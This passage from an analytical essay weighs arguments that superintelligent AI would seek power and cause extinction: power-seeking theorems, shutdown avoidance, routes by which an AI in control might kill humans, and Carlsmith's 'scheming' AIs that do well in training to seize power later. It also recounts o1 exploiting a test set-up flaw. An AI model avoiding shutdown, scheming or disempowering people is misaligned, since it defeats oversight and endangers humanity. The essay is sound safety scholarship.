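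If they are right, we may not need to know how many programs have each goal. In the formula for the lethal share, L(*g*) would be high for almost every goal *g*, provided that seeking power usually ends in human extinction. N(*g*) would then matter only if a great many programs had one of the few goals for which L(*g*) is low.

Bostrom claims that the aims on his list would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those aims. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that the inference fails because it ignores what an agent would have to give up. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible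 would be foolish to develop new technology first. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that even the claim that these aims are useful depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue such aims so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future (Thorstad 2024, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*). Most people want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without trying to destroy every rival.

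### Shuffling the rewards

"Most goals" also needs a measure, and using a uniform distribution over goals would need its own defence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) avoid assuming one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start with any reward function, which here gives a number to each state of the agent's world. They shuffle the numbers among the states in every possible way and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

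For example, suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes right, it can reach any of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently, which is state D. The four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. The robot maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with reward 4.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards. In 6 of them the 4 is at D, since the other three numbers can be arranged in 6 ways, and the robot shuts itself down. In the other 18 the 4 is at A, B or C, and the robot goes right. So the robot stays on in 75% of the assignments.

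Any four different numbers give the same result, but equal numbers can produce ties. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, there are only four distinct arrangements. The robot strictly prefers to go right when the 0 is at D and is indifferent in the other three arrangements, so it never strictly prefers to shut down.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutting down strictly better, swapping the rewards of D and A produces a function that makes going right strictly better. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many functions favour going right as favour shutting down. This holds for the permutations of each reward function separately, so the proof doesn't require assumptions about how likely each reward function is.

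The majority grows with the number of options. If going right keeps *m* end states within reach and going left leads to one, the share of permutations that favour going right is *m*/(*m* + 1) when the rewards are all different. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state but staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. With a thousand possibilities, more than 99.9% of permutations favour staying alive, even though most of the resulting reward functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

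They also define the **power** of a state, which is roughly the average reward the agent could get from there by acting optimally, across a range of reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. A state from which the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, and with three to choose from, the power is 3/4. These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function in the range gave 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to everything else, the shutdown state would have the most power. But a relabelling argument like the one above shows that states with more options have at least as much power under most permutations.

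The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent acts optimally.
- Rewards depend only on the state of the world.
- One set of options contains a relabelled copy of the other, as A, B and C contain a copy of D.

The most widely applicable results also require the agent to care about its long-run average reward. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares just the next state on the left with the next state on the right, so having more options later makes no difference to it. These results cover only where agents end up, so a robot that tends not to stay in a particular corner of a room may still pass through it.

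### Agents that make mistakes

Real machines don't act optimally, and they rarely have all the relevant information. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure that chooses between options based on a setting, such as a utility function. Roughly, the procedure is **retargetable** if changing the setting can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

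In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the setting from 1 to any other number changes the choice from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. A procedure that chooses A at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The count can stay the same even if the robot at the fork makes mistakes. Suppose it reaches the best end state 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. In the 18 permutations where the best state is on the right, it stays on 90% of the time. In the other 6, it shuts down 70% of the time. So the robot is still more likely than not to stay on in the same 18 of 24 permutations.

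Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the idea to a range of decision-makers, including optimal, random and learning ones, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. It concludes that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. The theorem supports this claim only for most settings of a procedure, and developers choose which settings to use.

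### What does the utility function score?

We got the same 18-to-6 majority when we split extinction into three futures, but that result depended on how we chose to describe the future. In Turner and colleagues' work, the structure of the environment determines how many states each action can lead to. This seems to avoid the problem, but someone still has to decide what the reward function scores.

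Imagine a machine that presses one of two buttons, L or R, three times. If its first press is L, this disconnects the buttons from everything else, so the later presses have no effect. If its first press is R, the next two presses lead to one of four different end states. There are two ways to count:

- **Score the end states.** There are five, the disconnected one and four others. With different scores, the best is among the four in 96 of the 120 permutations, so 80% favour pressing R first.
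- **Score the complete histories of presses.** There are eight, from LLL to RRR. Four begin with L and four with R, so exactly half of the 40,320 permutations favour each first press.

The machine and its buttons are the same in both cases. Turner himself has analysed such cases and found that the tendency to keep options open disappears when utility functions score complete histories of actions and observations, because every first action begins equally many histories. The tendency can return if the functions score only what the agent observes. If pressing L disconnects our machine and it then sees a blank screen whatever it presses next, L leads to only one sequence of observations, while R can lead to four. The tendency also returns if pressing L first stops the machine from pressing anything more, since only one history then begins with L.

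Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, points out that any behaviour, even random twitching, maximises some utility function over complete histories. The function can reward the agent for doing exactly what it does, as in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples. So we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises a utility function unless we restrict what the function can score.

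A defender of instrumental convergence could reasonably exclude most functions over histories. If we shuffle the scores of long button sequences, the highest-scoring sequence will almost always be a useless jumble, and a program that produced it would not outperform humans at anything. Superintelligent programs may therefore tend to have goals about results. But some goals concern both results and how an agent achieves them, such as curing a disease without deceiving anyone. Excluding the functions that favor useless sequences doesn't determine how common these mixed goals are.

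Even when we score end states, the answer depends on how we divide them up. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and each state consists of a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If we give our robot nine such states on the left and keep the three on the right, the best of the twelve is on the left in 75% of permutations. The same reasoning that showed avoiding shutdown to be optimal under most reward functions now shows that entering Dreamland is optimal under most of them.

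Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, developers could avoid the threat by offering it to them. If sophisticated agents would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then the number of states doesn't predict what they will do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown. He is quite sympathetic to the second answer.

It is also the more plausible answer for the paperclip maker, which would treat all nine dream states alike because none of them contains paperclips. But this explanation depends on knowing that the agent cares about something outside Dreamland, and a shuffled reward function is just as likely to give its highest score to counting sheep. Omohundro's informal argument still works if we assume that the agent wants large effects on the outside world, but the theorem was attractive because it seemed to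 need no such assumption.

### Choosing an agent's desires at random

Gallow allows every possible desire and asks what a superintelligent agent would probably do. He calls the agent Sia and represents her desires by a function that gives a number to each complete way the world might be. He then supposes that we know almost nothing about this function:

1. We expect the same score, on average, for every possible world.
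2. A world is as likely to score a given amount above that average as below it.
3. Learning the scores of some worlds reveals nothing about the scores of others.

He prefers what he calls grand-world decisions, in which the description of a world includes what Sia did to bring it about. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π may also dislike interrupting its calculations to collect resources, so he thinks we shouldn't assume it is indifferent to how it spends its time.

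His first probabilistic result is that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If her only options are to take someone's resources or leave them alone, she is equally likely to prefer either.

With three or more acts, she is biased towards those that leave less to chance, if we also assume that the scores of worlds follow the same bell curve. An act with many possible outcomes gets the average of their scores, which is less likely to be extreme than the score of a single certain outcome. The spread of our expectations about an act's score is proportional to √(Σ P(*w*)²), where P(*w*) is the probability that the act leads to world *w*. This quantity is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. Acts with a wider spread are more likely to be the best or the worst option. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, their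 chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

This bias doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow suggests that Sia might leave more to chance by making herself smarter, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. If she is a novel and disruptive agent, staying alive might also leave more to chance than ending her own life.

For decisions with several stages, Gallow finds two more biases, one towards acts that give Sia more choices later and one towards keeping her present desires. The first matches the count of permutations, since the best of our robot's four end states is on the right 75% of the time if their scores are independent draws from the same bell curve. But Gallow denies that wanting more choices is the same as wanting survival, resources or power. Getting rid of people, for example, could leave Sia with fewer choices because she would have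 fewer agents to interact with. His "bias" can also be very weak, since it means only that Sia is more likely to choose an act than she would be if she picked at random. If she had a hundred acts to choose from, a 2% chance of choosing one of them would count as a bias towards it.

In replies to commenters, Gallow explains that the bias towards keeping desires is only a bias against changing them. If Sia dies, she no longer has her desires, but she hasn't changed them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the usual argument for goal preservation, on the grounds that giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent still has.

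A weakness of Gallow's model is its assumption that worlds have independent scores. Anyone who likes a world with a billion paperclips will probably like a world with a billion and one almost exactly as much. Independent scores make a smooth goal such as "as many paperclips as possible" extremely unlikely, and extra resources are most obviously useful for goals of that kind. Gallow's even odds follow from treating each world's score as a separate draw, so they are no more neutral than Turner's permutations.

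### When can we rank options by power?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, reaches a result more favourable to instrumental convergence. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and tries to maximise its expected utility. Its utility function scores only the final outcomes and is drawn from a random distribution. Tarsney assumes very little about this distribution. It favours no outcome in advance, rules out no utility function, and gives probability zero to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

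Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent chooses that position with probability 1 and may accept some loss or risk to reach it.

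Survival roughly fits this definition. A dead agent has only one lottery available, while a living one could get about the same lottery by doing nothing and has others to choose from. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. But most real choices close some possibilities and open others, so neither option gives the agent everything the other offers.

We might try to compare such positions by relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, but this can weaken the result. Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is the upper lottery with A and B swapped, and the second is an extra option. A random agent is still equally likely to go either way, because agents who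 prefer A to B go up and those who prefer B to A would go down even without the extra option.

Tarsney then proves that no ranking of all possible positions can predict what random agents will do. With four outcomes, his example works like this:

| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 1/3 for each of the others | 1/2 for the chosen one, 1/6 for each of the others |
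| Agent that likes every outcome but one | expected utility 1 | expected utility 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | expected utility 1/3 | expected utility 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome, and an agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one good outcome. If most random agents are easy to please, they will usually choose the left-hand option, and if most are hard to please, they will usually choose the right-hand one. We need to know something about how agents get their utility functions to predict which option a random agent will take.

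The problem largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's utility function, no position is better than absolute power, and power close to it is nearly as attractive. His result therefore matters most if one AI system could come to dominate the world. It is much less predictive if future AIs have many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and may rule out things they want.

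An agent can also seek power without taking it from anyone else. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, and Tarsney leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs are random.

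### From permutations to the agents people build

Counting permutations gives each one equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. They also note that AI designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad shows how much this matters with an example about himself. He could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 permutations of these values, 18 make him prefer a crime, just as 18 of 24 made the robot avoid shutdown. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or that adding more crimes to the list would make him more dangerous, because his values came from his upbringing and his ability to learn,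 not from a random choice among the permutations.

The comparison shows that we need evidence about how AIs get their values before we can treat the permutations as equally likely. Turner and colleagues' model contains no training process that could supply that evidence. The comparison doesn't show that AIs will learn good values too.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, who divide a toy universe into regions made of bits. An agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into a useless X, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but values them more in some regions than in others. If a 1 is worth 1 point in the human region and 2 points elsewhere, the agent gains a point each time it uses up a 1 in the human region to make one elsewhere. Thorstad replies that the designers set these weights. If they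 make a 1 in the human region worth 3 points, the agent will bring resources into that region instead.

That change wouldn't necessarily help the humans, because the agent would fill their region with 1s whether or not the humans wanted 1s there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that it probably wouldn't help, since human preferences are complicated and the agent's preferences have nothing to do with them. Thorstad replies that these are separate claims that the theorems don't support.

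Turner has since warned against applying his theorems to trained networks, and now regards both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He says he spent thousands of hours on them because he mistakenly believed that reinforcement learning, which trains a system using rewards, produces a system that tries to get as much reward as possible. He argues that in modern methods the reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, so a network trained with rewards need not be seeking them. Its goals, if it has any, may differ from the reward function its developers chose, and we can't find out what those goals are by shuffling that function.

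## Would an AI that took control kill everyone?

Even if an AI sought control of the world and got it, human extinction would not necessarily follow. The quickest argument that it would, from the LessWrong exchange of 2011, is that achieving most goals would mean extinction because most possible states of the world contain no humans. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), still uses this argument, stating that most states of the world a superintelligence could try to produce "would be incompatible with human life".

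If states are arrangements of matter, the premise is hard to dispute, since almost every way of rearranging a city's atoms would leave nobody alive in it. But the step to the conclusion is flawed because it treats the AI as choosing a complete world from all the possible ones. A real AI would start from a world that already has humans in it, and might be indifferent to most of what it left alone.

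Suppose the world consists of ten switches, and humans live only while the first three are on, as they are now. Of the 1,024 possible states, 128 contain humans, so 87.5% do not. What happens to the humans depends on what the AI's goal covers:

- If the goal singles out one complete state as the best, and each state is equally likely to be that one, the humans die in 87.5% of cases.
- If the AI just wants the seventh switch on, it flips that switch and stops. It is still true that 87.5% of the states that satisfy its goal contain no humans, but the humans survive, because the AI had no reason to touch the first three switches.

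Counting states is therefore a reason to expect extinction only from goals that specify nearly everything about the world. To expect it from other goals, we need a reason to think that pursuing them would disturb the conditions that keep people alive.

### Three routes to extinction

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI entirely indifferent to humans would have a reason to kill everyone. An AI with a goal like "as many paperclips as possible" could always use more matter and energy, and people contain both. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". He adds that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first.

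Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, cover events that kill all or almost all humans, and present them as possibilities we can work to avoid. For an AI already in control, the main routes to extinction need different premises:

- **Use of resources.** The AI takes what people need to live. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* lists food, water, air and sunlight, along with human bodies. This route needs a goal that more resources always serve, and no motive for sparing people that outweighs the gain.
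- **Side effects of industry.** Factories and power plants wreck the climate. The AI needn't want anything that people have, but it must expand quickly on Earth and not bother to protect their habitat or build them a shelter.
- **Removal of rivals.** The AI kills people to stop them from interfering. For this, humans must still be able to do damage, and killing them must be easier or safer than guarding them.

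The gain from the first route may be small. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he had not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. He argues that an indifferent AI would burn it anyway if this produced more energy than it used, because the AI could harvest the Sun as well. Enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of energy collectors, would freeze the Earth even if the AI did nothing to the planet directly.

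Soares thinks it would be much easier for an AI to take people apart than to watch all of them for attempts to build a rival superintelligence. A commenter replied that such an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources. If the commenter is right, an AI is most likely to kill people to prevent rivals while its advantage is new and narrow, before its control is secure.

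### Goals with limits

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* accepts that maximising a utility function often leads to an interest in controlling everything. But it makes exceptions for functions that are easy to satisfy and for those that concern only the near future. We can extend the list of exceptions:

- bounded goals, such as making one paperclip
- short-lived goals, such as doing as well as possible in the next hour
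- local goals, such as keeping one room tidy, whatever happens outside it
- goals that inaction satisfies, such as switching itself off.

Some of these goals are less safe than they look. An agent that maximises expected utility and has no other use for its resources will build a laboratory to inspect its paperclip if that raises its confidence that it has made one from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. An agent that wants a room to stay tidy forever has a reason to guard against everyone who might come in. So a safe goal may have to be limited in several ways at once, or belong to an agent that stops when the result is good enough.

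Whether harmless limited goals are rare depends on how goals are weighted. Take goals of the form "make *k* paperclips, then stop". If a paperclip weighs a gram, the Earth's mass would make about 6 × 10²⁷ of them. If every *k* up to 10¹⁰⁰ counts equally, only about one in 10⁷² is below 10²⁸, so nearly all of these goals would use up the planet. A simplicity prior instead gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. It takes about 10 bits to write 1,000 in binary and about 332 to write a typical 100-digit number, so small targets get far more weight, and 1,000 paperclips need only a kilogram of wire. A few huge numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰ itself, also have short descriptions. So does the goal "make as many paperclips as possible", which neither calculation includes.

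Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives several reasons not to expect an "easygoing" superintelligence. One is that a utility function covering the AI's whole model of the world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort, so a simplicity prior would favour the unlimited goal. He compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that tries to keep every pawn. A version that gave up a pawn when it was sure of winning anyway would not be simpler to build. This is a fair point about programs that search for the best outcome, but the number of extra bits needed to specify the limits depends on the reference machine. Some limits are also standard in the theory of such agents. For example, Legg and Hutter give later rewards less weight.

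Yudkowsky also expects trained AIs to have messy goals with perhaps a hundred parts, and thinks at least one part would probably always benefit from a little more energy. If each part independently had a 5% chance of always benefiting from more energy, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one did.

His other arguments are about which AIs will end up existing, so they could be right even if most possible goals were limited. A lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, because that could be the easiest way to get its work done. And if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another.

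As evidence, he cites a security test of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test set-up, started a new copy of the software, and had that copy print the secret text o1 was looking for. This shows persistence in pursuit of a single piece of text, but a system can work very hard to get one thing without having any use for a second.

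### Would slight concern be enough?

Even an AI with an unlimited goal might spare us if doing so cost it very little. Yudkowsky calculates the cost of leaving a hole in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight could still reach the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of light with an area of π*r*², where *r* is its radius, and at the Earth's distance *d* from the Sun the light is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth's share is therefore

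π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Keeping only the people would be cheaper still. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth (ignoring the losses in turning light into food).

Christiano and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from numbers like these. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano guesses that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thinks the main drawback of sparing them is that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion, probably by more like a month than a year. Because the difference is so small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine what the AI does. He thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly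 about the civilization that made it. Humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

Yudkowsky replies with the example of Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion. $77 is about the same fraction of that fortune as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. Arnault won't give you $77 just because he could easily afford it; he would have to want to. If he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could pay for fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

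This answers people who argue from the size of the solar system alone, which Yudkowsky says is all he intends. It doesn't answer Christiano, who argues that the AI might want to spare us. The two hardly disagree about how little the AI would give up by doing so. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast interview, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would need to care about us only a very tiny amount to spare us. But he thinks that making it care a little is the same problem as making it care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time still needs all of the Windows 11 software.

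Measured by program length, he is right about any given value. If a description of human values takes 1,000 bits, it still takes 1,000 bits when those values get a billionth of the weight. But a much cruder value might keep us alive. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any beings that already exist. Such an AI would not want to create humans, and it would treat "octopus people" the same way, but it would leave us alone because we already exist.

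Another commenter expected that crude values would not protect us, because a superintelligence would find ways to satisfy "something about humans" that have nothing to do with keeping us alive and well. Soares similarly argues that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might replace us with an improved imitation, just as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. He would count that replacement as killing us. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares later answer "Not in the way that matters" and argue that most slightly human-like preferences would not give humanity "a slightly nice future". That is a higher standard than survival, since people can survive in a future that is not nice at all.

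The arithmetic about messy goals also applies to this dispute. If a goal has a hundred independent parts, each with a 5% chance of being unlimited, then at least one is almost certainly unlimited. But if each part also has a 5% chance of favouring our survival, then at least one almost certainly favours it. Yudkowsky would say that the chance of a part favouring our survival is far below 5%. Neither side can measure that chance for superintelligent programs in general, and some parts might favour our deaths.

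An AI might also spare us in order to trade with us. Yudkowsky compares offering a superintelligence our services in return for sunlight to offering Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault would only buy it if he couldn't get one more cheaply elsewhere. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both countries go on existing, and it didn't protect horses once there were cars. Christiano suggests a stranger kind of trade, in which humans who kept control in some possible futures could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that took this possibility seriously might spare us in case it was in such a simulation.

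Christiano therefore puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is war between AIs, in which gaining a few days could decide the winner, so no side could risk even a small effort to spare people. He also mentions weak AIs that kill people because they have no safer way to take control, and AIs with specific goals that conflict with our survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

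### Putting numbers on it

Ryan Greenblatt made a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He assumes that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. He then expects about half of the people alive to die, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, made up roughly as follows:

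| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that actively want people dead | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

The figure for industry depends mainly on whether the AIs would have even a slight motive to keep humans alive. Greenblatt thinks that without one, AIs with all the power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of expansion. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, so slight motives would save people in about 68% of cases (0.85 × 0.8). A slight motive might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, if several of them were racing to expand and couldn't coordinate, or if they never got round to so small a priority. He then lowers the risk somewhat, because the motive might be strong or the AIs might not want to expand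 quickly.

A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If that chance is 12% instead of 85%, caring a little would save people in only about 10% of cases. Most of the disagreement about extinction can therefore come from one probability that nobody knows how to measure. In the comments on Soares's post, Greenblatt himself first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

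MIRI is far more pessimistic. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls extinction the "default consequence" of artificial superintelligence. According to *The Problem*, the version of MIRI's introduction on its own website, the institute's research leadership puts the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This figure includes the chance that no takeover happens, so if extinction can come only through a takeover, the probability of extinction given a takeover must also be above 90%. On Greenblatt's figures, the overall probability would be at most about 25% even if a takeover were certain.

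### Losing control without dying out

Some of the survivors in Greenblatt's account would be badly off. An AI that cared slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep us in a shelter. Humanity would have permanently lost control of its future, but the program would not be lethal as defined here, because humans would still exist.

Many of the arguments for danger support only this loss of control. The theorems about power-seeking, where they apply, imply that an AI would have reasons to keep its options open, which might include preventing anyone from switching it off. It could do that by disarming people and guarding them. MIRI argues that an AI trying to push a ball up a hill would treat people in its way as obstacles, like a wall, but we can often get past a wall without demolishing it. The complexity of human values is a reason to doubt that an AI would build a future we would like,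 but it doesn't follow that we would be dead. Control would lead to extinction only if the AI had an unlimited goal and no concern for us, its industry made the Earth uninhabitable, killing everyone was the best way to win a conflict, or it positively wanted us gone.

Several people in this debate treat extinction as secondary. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* focuses on human survival but says it matters more that AIs would probably create nothing else of significant value in our place. Soares says he hasn't thought much about whether humans might survive on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, because he cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe. Christiano considers a chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. One commenter objected to Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will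 be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter compared overstating the chance of extinction to a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

The difference also affects the count of programs. If 99% of superintelligent programs would take control and a quarter of those would then kill everyone, about 25% would be lethal. But Greenblatt's quarter is a guess about AIs that people might build, so we can't simply apply it to arbitrary programs. A program that nobody had trained on anything human would have fewer ways to pick up either a slight concern for us or a wish to harm us.

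## Can ignorance justify treating all possible AIs as equally likely?

Even if 99% of possible superintelligent programs were lethal, we would need a further reason to think that the one people build will probably be lethal. Some people argue that our ignorance is that reason. We don't know which program people will build, and under the **principle of indifference**, we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to think any is more likely than the others. The probability that the program is lethal would then be 99%.

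Pierre-Simon Laplace relied on this principle, which later writers called the principle of insufficient reason and John Maynard Keynes renamed the principle of indifference. It gives the right answer for dice, but Belrose and Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that this is weak support, because manufacturers make dice so that each side comes up equally often. Even for a die, the principle fails if we treat every angle at which it could in theory come to rest as equally likely, because a die almost never stops on a corner.

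### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known problem for the principle in the 1880s. In his problem, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. If we draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

A chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. Bertrand gave three ways to work out the probability:

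- **Random endpoints.** Start the chord at a corner of the triangle, which makes no difference because the circle looks the same from every point on it. The triangle's corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if it ends on the arc opposite the starting corner. The probability is 1/3.
- **Random distance.** Pick a distance from the centre between 0 and 1, and draw a chord at that distance. Half of the range is below 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.
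- **Random midpoint.** Pick any point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as a midpoint. The point has to fall within 1/2 of the centre, a region with a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over some quantity, but spreading it evenly over distances spreads it unevenly over areas. We had the same problem when we counted rankings of possible futures. The share that put extinction first was 50%, 75% or 25%, depending on how we divided the futures up.

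According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference here requires only that turning the circle doesn't change the probabilities. Any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with that. For example, we get 90% by putting 90% of the probability on distances below 1/2 and making every chord direction equally likely.

### Two ways to rescue the principle

Jaynes believed that Bertrand's problem has a unique answer. The problem doesn't specify the circle's position, size or orientation, so he argued that moving, resizing or turning the circle shouldn't change our probabilities. He concluded that the answer is 1/2, which fits what happens if we throw long straws from a distance onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. The random-midpoint method fails his test, because chords chosen that way are spread differently across a smaller, off-centre circle than across the original.

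*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) disputes this, claiming that all three of Bertrand's answers follow from the same symmetries, because how we apply them depends on how the chords are selected. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle of indifference, but only if we state the problem unambiguously and apply the principle where the randomness occurs. For example, a chord will be long a third of the time if we choose its endpoints by spinning a pointer twice, but half the time if we throw straws.

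The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a similar restriction, in a passage that Belrose and Pope quote. If one quantity explains another, he would apply indifference only to the explanatory one. For example, suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to a metre. Indifference about the edge length gives a probability of 1/2 that the edge is under half a metre, but indifference about the volume gives 1/8. If a machine sets the edge length, that length explains the volume, so Huemer's rule gives 1/2.

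Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's rule, but they think people who worry about AI tend to rely on something like it. Under such a rule, if an AI had a slot for its goal, the goal would explain its behaviour, so we could treat all goals as equally likely. Belrose and Pope deny that trained AIs will have such slots. Carlsmith, whose report they were criticising, replied that explicit goals do sometimes explain behaviour, as when he buys a flight because he wants to go to New York.

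But even a goal that explains an AI's behaviour has causes. Training usually starts from random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and presents examples in a random order. Under Huemer's rule, we would therefore apply indifference to those starting conditions, then work out which goals training is likely to produce from them.

### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an advanced AI might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He calls such an AI a schemer. Training here means gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, each intended to improve its score.

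Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, it has to want gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them in the long run and believes that doing well now will help it get them later. So, in some sense, more of the possible AIs that do well in training are schemers than non-schemers.

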